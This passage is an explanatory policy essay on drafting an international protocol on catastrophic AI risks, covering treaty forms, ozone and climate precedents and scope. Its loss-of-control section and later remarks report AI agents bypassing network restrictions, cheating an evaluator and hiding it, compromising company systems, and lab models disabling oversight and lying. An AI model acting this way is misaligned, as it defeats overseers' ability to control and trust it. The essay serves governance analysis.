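# Designing an international protocol on severe AI risks to global public safety

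## What the protocol is for and the terms needed to follow it

An international protocol on severe AI risks would bind states to work together to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, and to limit the damage if one happens. No such protocol exists yet. The best-developed outline is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

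A company can train an AI system in one country, and people everywhere can use it or be harmed by it. A government can license, inspect and fine the companies on its own territory, but its citizens will still be exposed to a dangerous system built in another country. Most governments are in this position. The National reported in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries build almost all the leading models. The computing figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel also warned that many states lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, let alone restrain them.

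Even the two states with the leading AI companies have reasons to want an agreement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking what AI developers are doing requires cooperation with other countries. They also describe a race in which a state that makes its own companies slow down for safety has to worry that a rival will not do the same, so without an agreement both may neglect safety.

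### How developers build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose frontier status within a year as more capable ones are released.

Engineers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a network of simple processing units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the network's outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes two stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs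 they want and penalise the others. The resulting model is useful, but its developers understand its inner workings poorly.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. If $n$ chips each perform $r$ useful operations per second for $t$ seconds, the total is

$$C = n \times r \times t.$$

For example, 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would perform roughly $10^{25}$ operations (FLOP) in 30 days (about $2.6 \times 10^{6}$ seconds). The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this as one "with systemic risk". Lawmakers favor this measure because training computation tends to rise with capability and because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, computing power is a physical resource that outsiders can detect and count. But the link between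 computation and capability is an observed regularity, and capability is even more loosely linked to danger.

A superintelligence would be a system that greatly outperforms humans on most or all cognitive tasks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to decide together whether anyone should build one, and under what conditions. A few people at a handful of companies are making that choice now.

### Misuse

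The CIGI protocol names two dangers. The first is misuse, or weaponization, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause large-scale harm. The protocol's examples include an engineered pathogen that starts a pandemic and cyberweapons that disable critical infrastructure across the world. The main worry is that AI might put work that once took a team of specialists within reach of a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a reckless individual. AI will also help defenders, but nobody knows whether defence will keep pace.

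The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in a competition found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. This shows that misuse is happening, but not that misuse on a catastrophic scale is near.

In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold would-be attackers back. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argues that a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a non-expert build a weapon. He suggests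 testing this directly, for instance with a randomised trial of whether non-experts who use the model get further than those who don't.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user. Reinforcement learning rewards what developers can measure, so a model can learn to score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cass-Beggs and colleagues fear a much larger version of this problem. A very capable system with a goal its makers did not intend might deceive its operators, gather resources and evade shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal.

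The main new evidence comes from May to July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) bypassed network restrictions in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the episode as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He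 said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They had laboratory evidence of behaviours that could contribute to it. Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, and models had become better at recognising when they were being tested. But agents still lost track of long tasks, and no one had seen these behaviours combine. That survey used evidence from before December 2025, so part of the difference is that the systems have improved since then.

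The remaining disagreement is over the definition of "loss of control". The survey uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asks only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. The companies did eventually stop the agents, so the episode falls outside the stricter definition and arguably inside the looser one. Two computer scientists who commented on the 2026 incidents differ in the same way. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Anadolu, in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, that AI permanently escaping human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass", and he suspects companies of dramatising such events to advertise their products. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, whose speech Hindustan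 Times covered in *‘Significant loss of control’*, holds that significant loss-of-control events are already happening, since the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The two could agree on every fact of the incident and still disagree about whether control was lost. If a treaty made duties depend on a "loss of control" without defining the term, its parties would have to argue over the definition during an emergency.

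Governments that adopt the protocol would be committing to act against severe AI risks without an agreed estimate of how likely those risks are. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues surveyed find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour first. The UN panel gave no probability or date, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. In Reuters's article on the panel's July 2026 preliminary report, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophic harm, whether from AI on its own or from malicious users.

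### Treaties, conventions and protocols

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Negotiators usually settle a text first, then open it for signature. A state that signs becomes a signatory. It has declared its support, but for most treaties of this kind it does not yet have to carry out the duties in the text. Ratification is the formal act by which the state accepts those duties, normally after its parliament has agreed. The treaty enters into force, or starts to have legal effect, once it meets the condition set in its text, most often a certain number of ratifications. The states that have ratified it are then its parties. A non-party is a state that has not joined and has no duties under the treaty. If a text requires 30 ratifications, and 60 states sign but only 29 ratify, the treaty does not enter into force.

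A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared objectives, principles and procedures and leaves detailed duties for later. A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention that sets specific duties on one issue, and states join it separately. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes the framework convention as a two-step process, in which states first accept deliberately underspecified obligations and then fill them in through protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol are a well-known example.

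Letting states join each protocol separately allows eager states to move ahead on an urgent issue while others are still arguing about a different one. It also lets a state have the standing of a party to the convention while staying out of the protocol that would burden it. The United States and China have 90 per cent of the leading supercomputing power, so a safety protocol with 150 parties that included neither of them would leave most frontier development outside its rules.

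The convention CIGI has in mind is separate from the Council of Europe's existing Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, despite the similar name. The Council of Europe's treaty opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. States outside Europe can join it, and each country can decide how far to apply it to private companies, which are the ones building frontier AI.

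### Where the proposal comes from

Cass-Beggs and colleagues identified three global challenges that no government can handle alone: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its worldwide risks, and making legitimate decisions about a technology that could change everyone's future. Their framework convention would cover all three, and they sketched nine possible protocols under it, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use. They would negotiate one of these early, the Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI, or "Protocol on AI Safety" for short. They added that governments can work on several protocols at once and that other subjects may deserve the same speed.

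One of the three reasons they gave for the priority is severity, because misuse or loss of control could conceivably cost trillions of dollars and kill millions or even billions of people. This reason matters even if the probability is low, although it depends on extreme outcomes that they say "cannot currently be ruled out".

Another is that there may be little time. In 2024 the authors thought such harms might become possible within a few years or less, while calling the possibility small. Events since then have made the concern look better founded. According to Reuters, the UN panel's preliminary report estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held through a negotiation as long as the Council of Europe's, AI could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as complex by the end. The calculation is crude, and growth may slow, but a text could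 easily be out of date by the time states sign it.

The last reason, a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, is the weakest as it stands. The United States and China both showed this interest by signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that recognised significant risks from AI and the need for collaboration. But a state can want the world to avoid a disaster and also want to be the only country that doesn't slow down. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that states have strong incentives to break or ignore joint commitments. A shared interest may bring states into negotiations, but the rest of a protocol mainly has to ensure that they keep their promises afterwards.

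Official interest has grown since 2024. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that in September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. There are now three other drafts that serve as alternatives to CIGI's outline. The compute-cap treaty, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, would ban training above a global limit on computation. The conditional treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, would require audits of developers above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause the developers' work if the risks were unacceptable. The MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025, would halt development towards superintelligence.

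### What a drafter has to decide

A drafter faces the same decisions whichever of these they start from, in roughly the order below. Later decisions will force changes to earlier ones. For example, a duty may have to be rewritten if no one can verify it.

1. What legal form should the agreement take: a protocol under a framework convention, a treaty that stands alone, or something looser?
2. What is its objective, which harms and which AI systems fall within its scope, and what principles should guide its interpretation?
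3. How should it sort AI systems into risk tiers, and should the lines between them rest on training computation or on something closer to actual danger?
4. What must states do, permit or forbid in each tier?
5. When something goes wrong, whom must a state tell, and how quickly?
6. How can parties check that the others are keeping their promises without giving away commercial and military secrets?
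7. Which institutions does all this need, and by what vote should they decide?
8. What would bring reluctant states in, above all the ones with frontier developers, and what happens to a party that cheats?
9. How long should the limits last, what would justify loosening them, and on what terms may a state leave?
10. Who should negotiate the text, and in which forum?

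## Choosing the legal form

Governments that want to limit severe AI risks could write a new treaty in one of several forms, or do without one. The forms differ in how soon they bind anyone, how precise their duties can be and how easily states can change those duties as AI changes. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) contrasts a treaty's depth, meaning how precise its duties are, with its breadth, meaning how many states would find the text acceptable. More precise duties usually make a treaty acceptable to fewer states.

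### Five options

The quickest option is to rely on national law, voluntary commitments and existing international law, without a new treaty. A national government can act within weeks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. But one government decided this alone, and other states can't count on that government to act when the danger falls mainly on them.

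Existing international law covers every state but is vague. The customary no-harm principle requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not significantly damage other states. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas warn against underestimating such customary rules. But the principle does not specify which tests a government should require before a company trains a model, and a court would normally apply it only after damage has occurred. The OECD has documented more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, but Hoxtell notes that the vast majority are non-binding. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that national rules and company promises together leave a gap that no single state or industry group can close.

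A single detailed treaty puts all the duties into one text. One example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in March 1970 and obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The compute-cap treaty and the MIRI agreement also take this form. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction are generally more specific and more robust than framework conventions. But states seldom manage to amend a treaty with many parties, and they have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty that fixed a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP could keep that number for decades while developers learned to get dangerous capabilities from less computation.

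A few states can also make an agreement among themselves and open it to others later, though the choice of first members matters a great deal. An agreement between the United States and China would immediately cover most of the world's leading computing power. At their September 2026 summit, the two agreed to set up a hotline for AI emergencies. The law professor Lee Jae-min, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks emergency safeguards of this kind may be the minimum common ground available, since a global agreement could take years. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants bilateral agreements as a first step towards a worldwide ban. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would start with countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, which would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements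 (as summarised in PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime shows that a treaty written by a limited group can attract many parties yet put off some large states. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, counts 76 parties, more than the Council's 46 members. But Brazil stayed out until 2022, and India had still not joined when Villalobos and Maas wrote in 2024, partly because neither country had joined the negotiations.

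The CIGI protocol would combine two forms. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt it first under their framework convention, but they want it to apply to every country eventually. A drafter could instead attach a safety protocol to an existing convention. The obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

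The speeds in this table are rough estimates from past agreements.

| Form | Speed | Depth | Flexibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new treaty | Weeks to months | Deep in a few countries, absent in most | High | A government or company drops its rules when a rival gains ground |
| Framework convention with protocols | A few years for the convention, then anything from 3 to 20 years for a protocol | Shallow at first | High, since states can add protocols | States join the convention and refuse the protocols |
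| Single detailed treaty | Two years to more than a decade | Deep | Low | Leading states refuse it, or the text goes out of date |
| Small group, open to others later | Months to a few years | Deep if the members agree | High while the group is small | Outsiders reject a text they did not write, or form a rival group |
| Protocol to an existing convention | Saves one negotiation | Depends on the protocol | Limited by the convention's rules | The convention has the wrong members or exemptions for the new problem |

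### The case for and against a framework convention

Given the rivalry between the United States and China, Villalobos and Maas think one or two separate treaties are feasible if current trends continue. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded might then join China in a treaty with strict limits on risk and strong duties to share AI's benefits. A framework convention could include both groups, because the text would address each group's main concern and leave the details for later.

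Another argument for a framework convention is that it gives states time to learn. Under the Collingridge dilemma, named after the author of a 1980 book, people can steer a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is hard to change. A framework convention binds its members to general duties from the day it takes effect. It also sets up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member states, where they can work out detailed rules once they know more. The general duties are a minimum, so any government can go further at home.

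But a less ambitious government can treat the minimum as all it has to do. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames the delay in cutting emissions on the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. They also discuss an objection from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, which would be hard to answer with better drafting. States often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked on the details, and they will probably still be deadlocked when they negotiate the protocol. Some may ratify the convention and then refuse the protocol, while the convention gives the impression that governments have dealt with the problem.

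Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid, which would put detailed duties into the convention wherever states already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for moving waste across borders and left liability to a later protocol. Their AI convention would ban certain dangerous systems, create at least a basic system for verification, and list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

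The hybrid works only if states agree on something specific. Two UN General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI are part of the evidence for agreement, but a state can vote for those words while opposing every specific limit. Villalobos and Maas suggest several bans, including one on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now compete to build agents that carry out long tasks, so their governments would resist that ban much more strongly than they might have in 2024.

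### Ozone: binding cuts within three years

The ozone treaties are the main evidence that a framework convention can lead quickly to strict duties. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to "appropriate measures" and joint research but did not limit any chemical. The conference that adopted the convention also resolved to begin talks on a CFC protocol, aiming to adopt it in 1987.

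States met the target by adopting the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 30 months after the convention. The protocol took effect in January 1989. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. In 1990 states agreed to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

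### Climate: a slow protocol, then national pledges

The climate treaties began with the same form. States adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. Industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. In 1995 the parties set a deadline of 1997 for a protocol with firm targets, and they adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. Under it, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

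In July 1997 the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate protocol that set limits for the United States without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

This nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect at all. Kyoto needed 55 ratifications, and they had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17 per cent. Without both, the other countries could reach only

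$$100 - 36 - 17 = 47 \text{ per cent}.$$

The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005. An AI protocol with the same kind of clause, based on computing power rather than emissions, would be in a worse position because the United States has a large enough share of the leading supercomputers that it alone could keep the protocol from taking effect.

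Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but its emissions rose. In December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal, and its environment minister said that staying would cost about C$14 billion in emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounting for the period ending in 2012. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused targets after 2012.

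With the Paris Agreement of December 2015, states stopped negotiating each other's targets. Every party must submit a national pledge and renew it every five years, but it chooses the pledge itself and can miss it without breaching the treaty. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after states adopted it. States had regained speed and wide participation by accepting weaker obligations. This would be a poor trade for AI, because a country that pledged very little could still host the developer that causes a catastrophe.

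### Why ozone went faster

Both conventions were vague, and both led to a protocol with numerical limits by the date their parties had set. So a deadline, which is part of the hybrid design, seems to help produce a text. The two cases differed mainly afterwards, when governments had to ratify the protocol and comply with it.

Much of that difference came from the cost of the limits. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell substitutes. By contrast, almost every part of every economy depended on fossil fuels, and in 1997 nobody had a cheap replacement. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and had reason to want similar rules for foreign competitors. Its government also calculated that the country would gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than it would pay. The Senate approved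 it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

The two protocols also treated developing countries differently. Montreal gave them a later deadline and, from 1990, a fund to help them comply. It also backed its rules with limits on trade with non-parties. Kyoto gave developing countries no deadline, which was the Senate's main objection.

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, most of them in two countries, but restricting it looks more like restricting fossil fuels. A company that stops developing a more capable model has no substitute to sell for the same profit, and a government that restrains its companies may fear losing military and economic power to a rival. Governments had no real equivalent of that fear in the ozone talks. The Montreal Protocol also seems to have followed its framework convention unusually quickly. Villalobos and Maas point out that the two main protocols to the 1992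 biodiversity convention took effect ten and 21 years after the convention itself.

A drafter who chooses this form should therefore not plan on Montreal's timetable. It would be safer to negotiate the safety protocol alongside the convention and find out early what the United States and China would ratify.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce such risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider a ban or moratorium on uses that may be incompatible with human rights.

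The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each state either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which the state largely decides for itself. Each state must declare its choice. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch government website Overheid.nl.

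According to Hoxtell, the European Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only on government use of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The Biden administration had no general AI law from Congress to build on and did not want to pre-empt one. Civil society groups objected that most of the risks come from AI that private companies design and use.

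Article 3 also exempts national defence, and no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters for severe risks because a model can be dangerous before its release. The OpenAI agents that bypassed their network restrictions in 2026 did so during training and tests. A lawyer could argue that the convention covers such tests because they threatened other people's rights, but a safety regime should not depend on that argument.

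Even without the exemptions, the convention would be a weak defence against catastrophe. It gives states no common test for finding out in advance whether a model could help to cause a pandemic, even though a pandemic caused with the help of AI would violate human rights. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention focuses less on the risks of more advanced models and that its obligations mostly repeat existing international rules.

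The Framework Convention has also been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but this does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council. The Dutch treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still gave no date of entry into force for the EU after Albania signed in June 2026. Ratification has already taken longer than the serious negotiations, which lasted only about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

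A protocol on severe risks could still use the convention's conference of the parties, which would save the time needed to negotiate a new parent treaty. But China took no part in negotiating the convention, and Villalobos and Maas describe it as closed to states outside the original group unless all the parties agree to admit them. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the convention to cover national security partly because countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, would then be unable to join. This history would make the convention a poor starting point for a protocol that needs China's cooperation.

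### Are binding rules premature?

Some people think it is too early for a binding agreement in any form. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, asks whether states should use international law to govern AI at all, even if some international governance is desirable. In a 2021 Council of Europe consultation, a minority of respondents, particularly from companies and technical groups, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some argued that voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules.

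The concern about rigid rules is reasonable. Nobody knows which measure of a dangerous model will still work in five years, and if states write the wrong one into a treaty, they may be unable to remove it. A bad rule could also push research into countries outside the treaty or give governments false confidence.

But if states wait for certainty, a limit that would cause little disruption today may cause a great deal later, because companies will keep investing in the systems and governments will come to depend on them. The Montreal negotiators agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They could take that risk partly because the protocol let the parties adjust the cuts as the evidence improved.

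The objection is also stronger for some duties than for others. A fixed limit on training computation could be outdated within a year, but a duty to warn other states about a dangerous incident, or to have the legal power to stop a training run, doesn't require predicting which model will be dangerous. States could include duties like these in the text they ratify now and put numerical limits in an annex that they can change without ratifying a new treaty.

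## Writing the objective, the scope and the principles

If parties can change an annex without ratifying a new treaty, the main text has to limit what they may put there. Most of that limit comes from the objective, the article that states what the treaty is for. An objective seldom requires a government to do anything specific, but lawyers consult it whenever a later clause is unclear. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to read each clause in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". It also forbids a signatory to defeat that purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and it rules out exemptions incompatible with the purpose.

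An objective with two aims can cause disputes for decades. The preamble of the 1946 whaling convention refers to both conserving whale stocks and the orderly development of the whaling industry. When the parties voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Japan objected that they were ignoring the industry, and it left in 2019. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give their framework convention the objective of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI. A government that opposed a limit on training could cite "beneficial" in the same way, so the safety protocol needs its own, narrower objective.

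### A duty to cooperate, a ban or an outcome

The CIGI protocol's objective is to enable governments and others to collaborate effectively to prevent and mitigate severe AI risks. Most states could sign this, and the word "mitigate" leaves room for duties that apply after something has gone wrong, such as reporting an incident. But a state could claim to be collaborating because it attended every meeting and shared its research, even while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model. The outline's obligations do prohibit states from allowing a system that poses an "unacceptable risk" without international authorisation. In a dispute over what is unacceptable, though, a state that wanted to go ahead could argue that the treaty is mainly about collaboration.

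The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts by banning parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. They also may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

This objective justifies much more intrusive clauses later in the draft. The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and leaves runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP unmonitored, a hundredfold gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, since $3^{4.2} \approx 100$, an unmonitored run could reach the capability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today in a little over four years. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building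 superintelligence therefore also has to restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

The ban is too narrow in another respect, because a terrorist who uses an existing model to design a pathogen does nothing to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse too, but a clause aimed only at misuse would have little basis in their objective. Their preamble would also have states declare alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Many governments that take a 10 per cent chance of this seriously could not sign a text that presents it as certain.

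Small differences in wording matter. The paper's Article I has each party promise that it "does not" develop superintelligence, while the version on the website If Anyone Builds It uses "shall not", the usual wording for a binding duty. On the last day of the Paris climate talks, the United States refused to accept an article on emission cuts until "shall" was changed to "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

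Article 2 of the climate convention defines its objective as an outcome, stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". An outcome lets parties tighten their duties as they learn more, but it makes no particular state responsible for achieving it. The parties also took until 2010 to agree that "dangerous" meant warming of more than 2°C. They could, however, measure the gases and the temperature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, so parties to an AI treaty that relied on an outcome alone would have very little to check.

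A drafter could combine the better parts of these texts. The objective might be "to prevent catastrophic harm across borders from the misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it, and to limit such harm if it occurs". Cooperation would then be a means to this end, and the bans would be listed with the obligations.

### What counts as severe and global

Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI risks by severity and scope. Severity ranges from easily fixed harms up to death and irrecoverable damage, and scope ranges from one person to the whole world. A fatal self-driving car crash is severe but not a global risk, while mass unemployment could reach every country without directly killing anyone. The protocol would cover risks that are high on both measures.

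A cyberattack that shuts down one country's power grid for a month is harder to place. Thousands might die, all in that country, while the attackers and the AI developer were both abroad. The CIGI outline describes global-scale risks as "borne by all of humanity", which would exclude this attack. A better scope would cover any sufficiently large harm whose cause and victims may be in different countries. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A treaty would probably need a higher threshold, and it would have to refer to harm that a system could foreseeably cause, because a duty of prevention must apply before anyone has died.

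A Strategic Foresight Group report, summarised by ICT4Peace, names four extreme risks: AI-powered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. It treats them as global because they cross borders, escalate quickly and spread between sectors. Manipulation seems to fit better in CIGI's separate protocol on persuasion. It may well meet the report's criteria, but governments disagree about what counts as manipulation, and a government that censors its critics could use a clause on it to demand that foreign companies censor them too.

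In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) sees the major powers moving toward agreement on the most catastrophic risks. It cites frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, and an American statement that Washington and Beijing would work to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. GCSP co-hosted the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report, so its view is not independent support for that report. The examples suggest that states could agree to a protocol covering misuse by terrorists, but they don't show that states would accept the same limits on themselves.

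People might also lose control gradually, as AI systems that work faster and more cheaply replace them in one job after another. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention this possibility but concentrate on clearer dangers. If the protocol referred to "loss of control" without qualification, automating a government office could arguably fall within its scope. Drafters should either exclude gradual loss of control or name a body that can add it later.

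### Military and intelligence systems

The CIGI outline is ambiguous about whether its safety protocol would cover armed forces. It reserves a separate protocol for military AI, which suggests that the safety protocol would exclude them. But the duty in the safety protocol extends to everything within a state's "sphere of effective control", which plainly includes its armed forces.

The protocol would probably stall if it tried to regulate weapons. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed in November 2026 only to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to binding rules. The US Treasury secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with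 AI, but no written statement after their talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A complete military exemption, like the one in the Council of Europe's convention, would be worse. A government could exempt a company's most dangerous project by moving it into the defence ministry. People could lose control of a model on a military server just as they could on a commercial one. Scher and colleagues therefore include no military exemption in their ban, though they would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. They concede that other parties might find this unfair.

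The safety protocol could leave the conduct of war to other agreements and still cover every system that might escape human control, whoever runs it. This would not settle what to do about a state that deliberately builds an AI cyberweapon able to disable infrastructure worldwide. Such a weapon clearly fits the CIGI protocol's idea of misuse, and the states most able to build one are those whose membership matters most.

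### Development, use and existing models

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits states from using or transferring such weapons but does not ban their development. This makes some sense for lasers, since a weapon in storage injures no one. But an AI system can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, so the AI protocol has to cover development. The CIGI protocol and the MIRI agreement would both cover it.

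CIGI's risk tiers would apply to existing and proposed systems alike, so parties could decide that a model already in use was unacceptable. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models but prohibit further training on them above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft agreement's main limit by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to destroy their existing weapons and that international inspectors verify the destruction. The same approach would not work for published weights, because no government can recall all the copies and nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted.

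Scher and colleagues could be lenient partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They accept that states must control a model's use as well as its training if running it can cause a catastrophe. Models now seem closer to being that dangerous. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. The protocol could leave existing models lawful by default and let parties set conditions on how data centres run the most dangerous ones.

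### Defining the danger by its purpose

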